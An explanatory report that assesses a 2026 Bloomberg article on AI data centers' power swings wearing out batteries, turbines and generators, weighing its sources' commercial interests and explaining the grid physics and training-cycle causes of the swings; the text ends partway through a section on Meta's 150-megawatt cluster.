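# How AI data centers' power swings damage their own equipment: the August 2026 Bloomberg report and the evidence behind it

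## What did Bloomberg report, and who were its sources?

On 6 August 2026, Bloomberg's Naureen S. Malik reported in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that swings in power demand are making the centers' batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. AI data centers house the processors that train and run artificial-intelligence models. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city, and their demand can rise or fall sharply within seconds.

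Bloomberg interviewed more than three dozen power experts in the United States and Europe, including power suppliers, data-center developers, grid operators, utilities, investors, insurers, regulators and people who write technical standards. Almost all said the physical stresses on the facilities were evident, but far fewer described equipment breaking. Several people described cranks snapping off small gas engines, and one unnamed person described cracked turbines at Colossus, Elon Musk's xAI computing site in Memphis, Tennessee.

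Fortune ran the Bloomberg article the day it was published. A later reprint in Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, differs in one passage, about a planned campus in West Texas. In the Fortune version, Malik wrote that Microsoft required 99.999% reliability there. The reprint omits that requirement and adds another statement from the campus's developer, Chris James, about the need to plan a data center and its power supply together.

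### The claims and the people behind them

Eleven people appear by name, which leaves more than two dozen interviewees who do not. The table lists the main claims in Malik's article.

| Claim | Who made it | Named? | What they sell or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries installed to smooth demand have sometimes needed replacing within months or weeks | Amber Villegas-Williamson, Uptime Institute, and others who work with operators | Partly | Advises on data-center standards and reliability |
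| Half the demand of a one-gigawatt site can flicker on and off every few seconds | Shannon Miller, Mainspring Energy | Yes | Sells on-site generators |
| Demand can briefly reach 1.5 times design capacity, the level the site's equipment was sized to carry | Drew Baglino, Heron Power | Yes | Develops power-conversion equipment |
| Equipment cannot follow swings this fast | Jon Parella, Terraflow Energy | Yes | Sells large batteries |
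| Turbines have cracked at smaller UK data centers | Andrew Cunningham, GeoPura | Yes | Supplies hydrogen power |
| Cracks or wear can let current jump between conductors and damage chips | Jennifer Scanlon, UL Solutions | Yes | Tests and certifies technology |
| The main cost of a breakdown is idle computing capacity | Jason Hoffman, Switch | Yes | Builds and runs data centers |
| Extra engineering time moves power delivery in West Texas from 2027 to 2028 | Chris James, Joulent | Yes | Develops gas power plants |
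| Fluctuating demand can destabilize the grid and damage equipment elsewhere on it | Sreemant Roy, Schneider Electric | Yes | Sells electrical equipment |
| Nvidia is working to make power delivery smoother | Dion Harris, Nvidia | Yes | Sells AI processors |
| There is still an opportunity to "get it right" | Martha Symko-Davies, National Laboratory of the Rockies | Yes | Manages a program at a US government laboratory |
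| Cranks have broken off gas engines; new sites have too little stabilizing equipment | Several people | No | Power experts |
| Turbines at Colossus developed cracks | One person | No | Not stated |
| Some sites are running closer to 80% of the time than round the clock | One person | No | Helps finance data centers |

Five of the eleven named people work for companies that sell a remedy: Mainspring, Heron Power, Terraflow, GeoPura and Schneider Electric. Terraflow's commercial interest is the clearest. On 29 July, eight days before the Bloomberg article, its chief executive (whose surname Bloomberg spells Parrella) made much the same argument to a storage review at the US Department of Energy. The slides, *Built for Volatility* (Parella, 2026), claim that backup generators fail at "material" rates within 12 months and that load swings make lithium-ion batteries wear up to ten times faster.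 They cite no study for either figure, and they go on to propose Terraflow's own product, a flow battery, which stores its energy in tanks of liquid.

Parella told Bloomberg that running equipment through such swings was like shifting a Ferrari from sixth gear straight to first. Latitude Media's *Can flow batteries help fix data centers’ power volatility issue* includes a similar comparison, to a Ferrari going from first gear to fifth over and over. In that article, Parella also gave the company's reply to customers who prefer lithium-ion: "Come back to me in six months, once you’ve burned it out."

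The other four have similar interests. Mainspring Energy advertises its generators with the line "Ramp 0-100% for variable AI workloads", and its *Mainspring Appoints Former Cummins Chair & CEO Tom Linebarger as CEO* (June 2026) announced a push into the AI data-center market. Baglino's company, Heron Power, makes solid-state transformers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Solid State Transformers* (2026) explains that these change voltage with fast semiconductor switches and a small transformer, whereas conventional transformers rely on a magnetic core. St. John's *Heron Power raises $140M to modernize electrical transformers* reports that Heron has lined up 50 gigawatts of orders and that its first disclosed customers include the data-center developer Crusoe. GeoPura develops and runs hydrogen power units for data centers and other users, Enlit World reported, and Data Centre Magazine described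 its trial with the data-center operator Equinix. Schneider Electric makes uninterruptible power supplies and other equipment for keeping voltage steady.

Companies that sell a fix can still be right about the problem, and they are often the first to hear of it because owners call them when something breaks. But these companies all profit when more people believe in the problem, even though they sell competing fixes, so their agreement should not count as five independent confirmations. Some of them also do business together. Mainspring lists Schneider Electric as a partner, and Heron is developing equipment for Nvidia's next generation of servers.

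Villegas-Williamson is better placed than most of the named sources to judge the problem, because the Uptime Institute sells advice rather than batteries and works with operators in many countries. But its account of batteries replaced within weeks is secondhand, and Malik names no site where it happened. No named operator in the article describes a failure at its own facility. Hoffman, of Switch, spoke only of what would follow if essential equipment broke down early. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment about Colossus. The unnamed person who described the cracks there also said that batteries now relieve the turbines. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* supports the claim about batteries, naming Tesla's Megapack as the system chosen for Colossus, but Malik gives no second source for the cracks.

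The article gives no failure rates and no count of affected sites. It also cites no published engineering investigations. Such an investigation could show whether a given turbine cracked because of power swings or because of a manufacturing defect, poor maintenance or overuse. The article's only documentary evidence comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC's findings are about how well computer models represent data centers, not about broken equipment.

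Such numbers may not be public. An Investor's Business Daily article, excerpted in skybrian-links' *AI data center turbines, backlogged for years, are suffering early deaths*, said data on the extent of turbine damage are scarce because operators are secretive and the problem is new. The article's main expert co-wrote a Pennsylvania State University study partly funded by Tesla, which sells batteries meant to address the problem. The OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* lists the reported damage as an AI incident, but an AI system wrote that classification from press coverage, so it doesn't independently confirm the reports.

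There is better evidence for the swings themselves and the strain they cause. *Could a New Kind of Power Supply Help Make Data Centers Grid-Friendly* (McDermott-Murphy, 2026), written for the National Laboratory of the Rockies, reports that a data center's consumption can jump or plunge in less than a second, and can do so several times within a minute. The laboratory's engineers also built a scaled-down data center with its own power sources and drove it with energy data from an AI company. According to the laboratory's *How To Power a Data Center*, the cyclic demand twisted the generator's shaft, and the engineers expected the generator to wear down soon unless the strain was relieved. Batteries and fuel cells relieved it. The experiment makes the mechanism believable, but it doesn't show how many generators in the field have been damaged.

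The laboratory has industrial ties too. Companies help pay for Agora, its test bed for large electricity users, and Schneider Electric is among the partners already using it, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Launches Agora, First-of-Its-Kind Large-Load Grid Integration Test Bed* (2026). Malik dated the test bed to 2025, which is the year of the laboratory's data-center simulator, but the laboratory unveiled Agora in May 2026.

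### Power, energy and frequency

Power is the rate at which a machine uses or delivers energy. It is measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. In an article on the West Texas project, Fortune (2026) reported that 2.5 gigawatts is enough for nearly 2 million homes, so one gigawatt would supply a little under 800,000.

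A large battery is rated both for how fast it can deliver energy and for how much it holds. Terraflow's standard block delivers 25 megawatts and holds 250 megawatt-hours, so it can run at full output for ten hours.

Power swings involve a lot of power but very little energy. At Miller's one-gigawatt site, where half the demand comes and goes, a 500-megawatt rise lasting one second uses an extra 500 million joules, or about 139 kilowatt-hours. An average home in Fortune's comparison uses that much in four to five days. The speed of the swings strains the equipment, because some machine has to supply an extra half gigawatt almost instantly and then stop supplying it.

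On an ordinary grid, that machine is a generator. Grids carry alternating current, which switches direction and back 60 times a second in North America and 50 times a second in Europe. This rate, measured in hertz, is the grid's frequency. Power lines store almost no energy, so generators must produce at every instant what customers are using, plus what is lost along the way.

The rotors of conventional generators spin in step with the frequency. When demand jumps, the generators deliver the extra electricity immediately, before their turbines receive any extra fuel. The energy comes from the rotors' motion, so they slow down and the frequency drops. When demand falls, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises. Control devices called governors then adjust the flow of fuel or steam, but a large machine may need several seconds to respond.

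Inertia covers the gap. In power engineering the word means the energy stored in spinning generators, which slows any change in frequency. A standard formula gives the initial rate of change:

rate of change of frequency = (f × ΔP) ÷ (2 × H × S)

f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the gap between the power going into the generators and the power coming out, and S is the combined rating of all the generators. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds the generators could deliver their full rated power from their rotation alone. Four seconds is a reasonable round figure for large machines.

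If demand jumps by 500 megawatts on a 60-hertz grid with 500 gigawatts of spinning generators, the frequency begins to fall at 0.0075 hertz per second, which hardly anyone would notice. At an islanded site, one that runs on its own generators with no operating grid connection, the same jump would make the frequency begin to fall at 2.5 hertz per second if the generators total 1.5 gigawatts. Relays on North American grids start cutting off customers when frequency has dropped by roughly half a hertz. The islanded site would drop that far in a fifth of a second, long before a governor could do much about it. So a data center's own swings affect it far more when it makes its own electricity than when it is on a large grid, unless batteries or other fast equipment make up the difference.

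A data center can also upset the balance between supply and demand by disconnecting all at once, for example when its protective equipment reacts to a disturbance on the grid. Generators then produce more power than customers use, and the grid's frequency rises. Malik's article is mostly about oscillating demand, and a site can have either problem without the other.

### From the grid to the chip

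Grid electricity travels at high voltage to reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires. A substation transformer at the edge of a data center lowers the voltage, and transformers near the computer halls lower it again, to a few hundred volts. A conventional transformer does this with coils of copper wire around an iron core.

Many developers also generate electricity on site, often because a grid connection would take years. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power because it comes from the customer's side of the utility's meter. Some sites use gas turbines. According to Penn State, a gas turbine compresses air, mixes it with fuel and burns the mixture. The hot gas then expands through a set of blades and turns a shaft that can drive a generator. Other sites use piston engines, in which cranks convert the pistons' back-and-forth motion into rotation. Most data centers also keep diesel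 generators for outages.

The next component is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics that keeps the computers running through a power interruption until the backup generators start. In a common design, the UPS converts the incoming alternating current to direct current and back again, with the battery connected between the two conversions. The battery usually discharges only when the outside supply fails or goes out of range. So in normal operation, a change in the computers' demand passes through the UPS to the transformers and generators upstream, unless engineers have set the battery to absorb it.

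Cables run from the UPS to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the processors. Power supplies in or beside each rack convert the electricity to direct current, and smaller converters lower it to about one volt at the chip. According to Gerber (2026), which draws on an industry white paper, data centers today may have batteries in outdoor installations that can interact with the grid, in indoor UPS rooms, and in backup units in or next to the racks. An outdoor installation is called a battery energy storage system, or BESS, and can usually supply power for an hour or more. Emerging designs send direct current to the racks at 800 volts, which changes where the electricity is converted and allows rack batteries to be used for more than backup during outages.

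The processors turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, which pumps, fans and chillers carry away. This cooling equipment draws on the same site supply, so voltage disturbances can reach it too. Its workload follows the heat, which builds up and fades more slowly than the processors' power demand.

Engineers designed most of this equipment to handle outside disturbances, such as a lightning strike or a failed power line. But power swings start in the chips and travel back through the racks, the UPS and the transformers to whatever generates the electricity.

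## Why does training an AI model make power demand swing?

The swings start in the chips that train the model, which are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. One GPU would take far too long, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands. These GPUs must all use the same parameter values, so they stop and start together.

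### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle, called a step or iteration, a huge number of times. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, describe the cycle in a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia:

1. Each GPU takes its own share of a small batch of data and runs it through the model to produce predictions. This is the forward pass.
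2. In the backward pass, each GPU works out how the parameters should change to make those predictions better. The results are called gradients.
3. The GPUs exchange their gradients over the network and add or average them, an operation known as all-reduce.
4. Every GPU updates its copy of the parameters, and the next step begins.

During the two passes, a GPU's arithmetic units are close to fully busy and the chip draws close to its rated power. During the exchange, the GPUs are mostly moving data over the network and their arithmetic units do little, so each GPU's power can fall almost to its idle level. In this method, called synchronous training, no GPU can begin the next step until it has the combined gradients, so the fastest ones wait for the slowest. Then they all start computing again at once.

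Power also varies within each pass. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of individual GPUs ten times a second during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The forward pass produced a short burst of high power. The backward pass took longer and its power varied more. A typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) describes brief drops in power in servers built around Nvidia's H100 GPU. When developers split a model across several GPUs, each GPU's power drops when it has to wait for intermediate results from the others, which happens sometimes.

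Computing typically fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, according to GPU studies cited in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given piece of text, can spend over half of each cycle communicating.

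Choukse and colleagues describe power falling almost to idle during the exchange, but *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) notes that a GPU often still draws 60–70% of its peak between batches, because the hardware does not fully lower its clock speed for such a short gap. Developers can shorten the wait by sending some gradients while a GPU is still calculating others, although most training of this kind still has a significant pause at the end of each step.

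Developers could avoid the pause with asynchronous training, in which GPUs don't wait for one another, but some GPUs would then work from out-of-date parameters. Choukse and colleagues say this method has drawbacks for the model's accuracy and for how well training settles on a good result (convergence).

### Checkpoints, stalls and crashes

The pause at the end of each step is the most regular cause of large swings. Other interruptions are less frequent, but some last much longer. The table gives the timescale of each cause, using figures from Choukse and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), and *EasyRider* (2026) by Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues at Stanford University.

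| Cause | Effect on demand | Timescale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter operations within a step | Small dips between bursts of computing | Milliseconds | SemiAnalysis |
| Exchange of gradients | All GPUs drop and then resume | Repeats once a second or faster on some jobs, once every tens of seconds on others | Choukse and colleagues |
| Slow GPUs and network stalls | Most GPUs wait for a few | Up to a few seconds | SemiAnalysis |
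| Checkpoints | Demand drops while the system saves the model | Every few minutes; estimates of the length run from milliseconds to tens of seconds | Jensen and colleagues; SemiAnalysis; Uptime Institute |
| Crashes | The whole job drops without warning | Falls within a fraction of a second and stays low until the job restarts | Jensen and colleagues |
| Start or end of a job | Demand climbs from idle or falls back to it | Once per job; low demand lasts until other work begins | SemiAnalysis |

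Engineers call a GPU that finishes late a straggler. Every other GPU waits for it, so one slow chip can delay a hundred thousand. Network faults have the same effect, and larger jobs have more equipment that can go wrong. SemiAnalysis reports that in clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs, network problems during all-reduce sometimes leave the chips idle for up to a few seconds.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training run that developers can resume from after a failure. SemiAnalysis says a checkpoint typically lasts a few milliseconds, whereas the Uptime Institute says power shoots back up tens of seconds later. The estimates probably differ so much because developers save their work in different ways. Some copy the model to ordinary memory, resume training almost immediately and write the copy to disk in the background. Others wait until the whole copy is on disk before they resume.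 In Wang and colleagues' recordings, computing largely stopped during a checkpoint and power settled near the level of an idle GPU.

A crash can make power demand fall very steeply. A second paper, *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), presents a power trace for a 40-megawatt cluster, derived from a training job on H100s. When a fault stopped the job, demand fell at up to 193.7 megawatts per second. At that rate, demand would drop by 40 megawatts in about a fifth of a second. A modern 200-megawatt gas turbine may be able to change its output by only 0.5 megawatts per second, nearly 400 times more slowly.

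A crash like this is not a mass disconnection, because the site stays connected to its power supply.

### Why unrelated jobs average out

Ordinary cloud data centers also run jobs whose power demand rises and falls, but their total demand changes slowly because a large operator runs many millions of small jobs for different customers, and one job's peak usually coincides with another's lull. Scheduling software also staggers the starts over several seconds to smooth demand further, according to the EasyRider paper by Jensen and colleagues.

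Power engineers call this effect load diversity, and grids have relied on it for a century. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, point out that it works even when all customers have the same reason to use more electricity. In a heat wave, every air conditioner in a city works harder and total demand goes up. But their compressors switch on and off at different moments, so the total doesn't jump from second to second.

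The averaging follows a simple rule. Suppose there are N loads, each with an average power of μ and a typical fluctuation of σ around that average (its standard deviation). If the loads are independent, some go up while others go down, and the total fluctuates by only √N × σ. Its average is N × μ, so:

relative fluctuation of independent loads = (√N × σ) ÷ (N × μ) = (σ ÷ μ) × (1 ÷ √N)

Relative to their total, 10,000 independent loads therefore fluctuate one hundredth as much as a single load. If the loads move in step, their fluctuations simply add up:

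relative fluctuation of synchronized loads = (N × σ) ÷ (N × μ) = σ ÷ μ

N has dropped out, so a synchronized cluster swings by the same percentage as one of its GPUs, however large it is.

Take a job on 100,000 GPUs that each draw 1,000 watts while computing and 300 watts while waiting. At every pause, demand falls from 100 megawatts to 30:

100,000 × (1,000 − 300) watts = 70 megawatts

If each step takes two seconds, demand drops and recovers 43,200 times a day, a frequency of 0.5 hertz.

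If the same GPUs ran 100,000 unrelated jobs, each spending half its time at each power level, total demand would average 65 megawatts and typically differ from that average by about 0.11 megawatts. With the same split between computing and waiting, the synchronized job swings 35 megawatts above and below the average.

Chaudhary and colleagues reach a similar figure for real hardware. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and draws about 100 when idle, so 100,000 of them swing by 60 megawatts. They assume a tenth of the electricity is lost before it reaches the chips, so the swing is 66.7 megawatts at the grid connection. They treat this as a worst case. Real GPUs draw more than idle power while communicating, steps vary a little in length, and power-smoothing measures reduce the swings. If the GPUs in the 70-megawatt example fell only to 60–70% of their peak, as in *AI Load Dynamics*, the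 swing would be 30 to 40 megawatts.

### What operators have measured

The data-center industry first noticed these swings in 2023, when the first very large training clusters came online, according to the Uptime Institute. Meta described them publicly in July 2024 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024). In a passage that SemiAnalysis quotes, the paper reports that tens of thousands of GPUs could change their power use at the same time because of checkpoints, exchanges between GPUs, or the start or end of a job. Demand could change instantly by tens of megawatts, "stretching the limits of the power grid".

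That passage gives only an order of magnitude. According to SemiAnalysis, the cluster has 24,000 H100s and 30 megawatts of computing capacity. A 20-megawatt swing would have been two-thirds of that capacity, which would mean that power use rose or fell across most of the cluster at the same time.

In February 2025, Google reported swings of the same size, tens of megawatts, in clusters running its latest training jobs (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025, *Balance of power*). The changes could be almost instantaneous and recur every few seconds for weeks or months. Google trains models on chips of its own design, called TPUs, so the problem isn't limited to Nvidia's hardware.

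Google also compared power swings at cloud and AI data centers in a chart it showed at a 2025 conference of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware. The swings were about 1.5 megawatts at the cloud data center and 15 megawatts at the AI data center. SemiAnalysis, which reproduced the chart, calls this a difference of about 15 times, but the two figures give a factor of ten. Part of the gap could also be due to the sites being different sizes.

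Choukse and colleagues published power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 servers, along with the frequencies that make up the pattern. Any repeating pattern is a sum of smooth waves with different frequencies. In this trace, the variation was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz, meaning waves that repeat every five seconds to every third of a second. These frequencies matter because turbine shafts and long power lines have natural frequencies, and a swing that matches one can build up.

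Even a job with perfectly regular steps produces several frequencies at once, because its demand jumps between two levels instead of rising and falling smoothly. Chaudhary and colleagues give the size of each wave. If demand swings by ΔP and the GPUs compute for a fraction d of each step, the wave at n times the step frequency has this amplitude:

amplitude = (2 × ΔP ÷ nπ) × |sin(nπd)|

In the 70-megawatt example, if the GPUs compute 80% of the time, the power swing has an amplitude of about 26 megawatts at 0.5 hertz and 21 megawatts at 1 hertz. So a job that takes one step every two seconds can also disturb equipment sensitive to once-a-second swings.

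Jensen and colleagues used a version of Choukse and colleagues' trace to test EasyRider, their battery-backed power supply for racks. They describe a rack whose power drops by 80% within milliseconds. This doesn't independently confirm Choukse and colleagues' findings, because both papers use the same readings. The deepest dips in the test trace come about every 22 seconds (0.045 hertz), a frequency well below the range that Choukse and colleagues emphasized. Jensen and colleagues also say that a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 megawatts to 7. At 700 watts each, 50,000 GPUs would draw 35 megawatts, and an 80% drop would leave 7, so both figures look calculated rather than measured at a site.

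Shannon Miller told Bloomberg that half of a one-gigawatt site's demand can flicker on and off. An 80% drop makes that more believable. It could happen if nearly all the site's GPUs were working on one job. The site's total demand would fall by a smaller percentage than its racks' demand, because pumps and fans keep running during the pauses. Splitting the site among several jobs would also reduce the swing. By the 1/√N rule, the combined demand of four unrelated jobs of equal size would fluctuate half as much as that of one large job, although their pauses would sometimes coincide.

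Newer chips may make the swings steeper. Across 1,788 fine-tuning runs, Wang and colleagues found that H100s and the later H200s used less energy for each piece of text than older GPUs, but their power draw was higher and changed faster. Their main set of runs used only four GPUs at a time, and the sensors could not capture changes faster than a tenth of a second.

### Inference

Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU spends much of its time fetching data from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that a GPU draws 80–90% of its rated maximum power during prefill and 40–60% during decode. A server's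 demand can therefore change sharply in less than a second as requests arrive and finish.

But users send their requests at different times, so one server's prefill overlaps with another's decode and much of the variation should cancel out. The Uptime Institute says inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. Bashir and colleagues describe demand at inference sites as smooth, with a daily rhythm that follows people's use.

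In 2026 measurements of 405 inference runs, Wang and colleagues found that power swings depended heavily on the timing of requests. Under a constant supply of requests, power rose and fell between prefill and decode but didn't return to idle. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the GPUs ran out of work between them, and the gap between low and high power widened from about 20 watts to 1,100 watts. The steepest changes also became about 20 times faster. GPUs that share a model speed up and slow down together, so their swings add up within a server.

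Heavy use steadies power demand, because a GPU at its power limit cannot draw any more. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found this in a server running Meta's Llama-3 70B. The server's power rose with the number of prompts up to about 325, then levelled off at 2.8 kilowatts.

Software can also change the shape of the swings. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) tested a method that processes long prompts a piece at a time. Demand ramped more gently, but peak power hardly changed, although the researchers had expected the method to flatten the power spikes.

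These experiments measured GPUs and servers, but the figures for larger installations come from simulations and statistical estimates. Wilkins and colleagues combined simulated servers into a simulated site, and *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* estimated the effect on a whole fleet by repeatedly resampling its measurements. Wang and colleagues list facility-level measurements as future work. So there is good evidence that inference makes a server's power demand swing, but these studies do not show that an inference site's demand swings by tens of megawatts.

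In June 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that power swings from inference would become a problem too, though a smaller one than those from training. Some of the newest models are so large that many servers have to work together on each request, and they can all stall while waiting for data from one another.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training to improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. During inference, the model generates many answers to a set of problems. A program or another model scores them, and a training phase then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

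*History Rhymes* (2025) found that generating the answers took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. Some answers are much longer than others, so GPUs finish at different times. In one step, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Power should therefore fall in stages as more GPUs run out of work, whereas in ordinary training it drops on all of them at once. The GPUs then work in sync again during the training phase.

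Newer systems avoid much of this waiting. *ReFlow* (2026) describes designs in which one group of machines generates answers while another trains the model. The cluster therefore no longer switches from one task to the other all at once. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the resulting power levels for Olmo 3, a family of language models. The GPUs that generated answers averaged about 600 watts, while those that trained the model averaged only 130 to 220 watts because they were often waiting for new answers.

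Averages can still hide large swings. A GPU that spends one-sixth of its time at 700 watts and the rest at 100 watts averages 200 watts. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the average power of each phase, but for only 32 H100s. Neither study tracked demand from second to second at a large site, so the size of the swings from reinforcement learning remains unclear.

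## Can a one-gigawatt data center briefly draw 1.5 gigawatts?

Drew Baglino told Malik that power use can spike as much as 50% above a data center's design capacity, so a one-gigawatt site might use 1.5 gigawatts "for a split second". Individual GPUs do exceed their rated power by that much for a few thousandths of a second at a time, but the published evidence that a whole site does so is much weaker.

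The article gives no site, duration or definition of design capacity, so Baglino could have meant any of several limits.

| Limit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal design power (TDP) of a chip | Power that the chip can draw continuously, and that its cooling must remove as heat | 1,200 watts for each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 |
| Electrical peak of a chip | Higher power that the chip may draw very briefly | 1.5 times TDP for up to 5 milliseconds, under one industry specification |
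| Rack budget | Power that the operator sets aside for a rack | 49.2 kilowatts for 36 GPUs at a Meta site |
| Design capacity of a site | Power that the site's electrical equipment can carry continuously | 150 megawatts at the same site |
| Contracted limit | Most power that the site may take under its agreement with the utility | Differs from site to site |

The limits also apply over different lengths of time. Utilities compare a customer's planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues, although some also restrict changes within a second. Manufacturers' rack ratings can be averages too. In TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo says the 132-kilowatt rating of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack refers to average power in continuous operation. A poorly designed rack could peak above it.

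### How far GPUs exceed their ratings

A GPU overshoots its power rating when its work changes faster than its power controller can react. *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker AMD and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, examines this problem. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, many of which finish in less than a millisecond. The controller adjusts the chip's clock speed only every one to a few milliseconds, based on recent activity. If a demanding kernel follows an easy one that let the clock speed up, the GPU exceeds its power rating until the controller reacts.

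Large overshoots can damage the voltage regulators that feed the chip, so an Open Compute Project specification limits how high each peak can go based on how long it lasts. The table applies those limits to a 1,000-watt GPU. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Highest power allowed | Longest duration | Energy above the rating | Effect on a one-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
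| 2 × TDP | 20 microseconds | 0.02 joules | +0.002% |
| 1.7 × TDP | 2 milliseconds | 1.4 joules | +0.14% |
| 1.5 × TDP | 5 milliseconds | 2.5 joules | +0.25% |
| 1.25 × TDP | 10 milliseconds | 2.5 joules | +0.25% |
| 1.1 × TDP | 20 milliseconds | 2 joules | +0.2% |

Baglino's 50% is the same as the 5-millisecond limit, though nothing in Malik's article says where the figure came from.

Jain and colleagues also measured the peaks on an AMD MI300X, which is rated at 750 watts. In AI workloads, about 80% of the peaks were no more than 1.2 times the rating. The highest reached 1.7 times, but such peaks made up less than 1% of the total. The sensors averaged power over a millisecond, so they would have missed shorter, sharper peaks. When the researchers averaged the readings over 50 milliseconds instead, the power looked steady. The AI workloads were inference, fine-tuning and image generation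 on a single GPU, so the results provide little evidence of whether thousands of GPUs peak together.

Nvidia has published less about its own chips' peaks. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, say that data-center GPUs can exceed their TDP on a timescale of about 50 milliseconds while their average over a full second stays within it. Operators can lower the permitted peak on a GB200, but only to 1.1 times TDP. Nvidia's tuning guide for GB200 racks, *Power and Thermals*, discusses power swings but doesn't give a peak figure for the rack.

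Meta uses these overshoots deliberately. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's hardware can supply AMD's 1,000-watt MI350X with an average of 1.36 times the chip's rated power over 50 milliseconds, as long as the chip averages no more than 1,000 watts over a full second. Meta's engineers tuned the power controller to use this extra power for the most demanding kernels, and production training of recommendation models ran 3–6% faster.

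The peaks are likely to grow in absolute terms as chips' power ratings rise. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, Nvidia has raised the power rating of its Rubin GPU by 500 watts, to 2,300 watts. A 50% overshoot on that chip would be 1,150 watts, nearly the full rating of a GB200 GPU.

### From the GPU to the site's meter

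A peak must pass through several small stores of energy before it reaches the utility's meter. Jensen and colleagues say that regulation circuits smooth out sub-millisecond events on individual processors. Longer peaks reach the rack's power supplies. Choukse and colleagues say that designers normally intend the peaks to stop there, but that some systems may let them through.

The newest power supplies can store enough energy to cover such peaks if they last only milliseconds. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a design with 65 joules of capacitor storage for each GPU. A capacitor stores electric charge and can release it almost instantly. A 1,200-watt GPU running 50% over its rating needs an extra 600 watts, which takes 3 joules over 5 milliseconds or 30 joules over 50 milliseconds. At that rate, the capacitors would be empty after about a tenth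 of a second.

Older supplies offer less protection. When Nvidia tested them during a training job, the rack's power draw from the building rose and fell much as its consumption did. The new supplies cut the peak by 30%. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) also describes sudden surges that start in the GPU and spread through the power supplies to the rack's wiring, but the peaks it describes approach the equipment's rated power rather than exceeding it by half.

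Engineers usually calculate AC power over at least one full cycle, which lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 hertz. So a 50% overshoot lasting 5 milliseconds would raise the average for that cycle by only 15%, even if no component reduced it along the way.

The GPUs would also have to peak at the same moment. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, found that the peaks of different GPUs and racks are milliseconds apart even in synchronous training. Differences that small hardly affect a one-second pause, but they greatly reduce the overlap between 5-millisecond peaks. If such peaks began at random times over 20 milliseconds, only about a quarter of the GPUs would be peaking at once, and a 50% overshoot on each chip would become 12.5% across all of them. However, the timing isn't fully random. In a test on GB200s, Choukse and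 colleagues saw overshoots each time the workload resumed, which is when the GPUs in a training job are most closely synchronized.

Even if every GPU surged at once, a site might not reach 1.5 times its capacity, because GPUs account for only part of its demand. Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs, which Meta at first limited to 960 watts each, or about 80 megawatts in total. If every GPU ran 50% over that limit at the same instant, and nothing absorbed the surge, the site would need 40 megawatts, or 27%, more than its capacity. If the GPUs could instead reach 1.5 times their full 1,200-watt rating despite the lower limit, the excess would be about 70 megawatts, or 46%. So Baglino's figure isn't physically absurd for a whole site, but reaching it would require nearly all the GPUs to surge far past their limit within the same few milliseconds,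 with almost nothing absorbing the surge.

### Meta's 150-megawatt cluster

Meta's experience after it switched the cluster on suggests the opposite. The company had to choose a power limit before the GPUs were available, so it used simulations. These predicted that cutting each GPU's power from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5%, so the same electricity supply could support more GPUs running a little slower. Meta chose 960 watts and calculated that the cluster would do about 11% more work than it would with fewer GPUs at full power.

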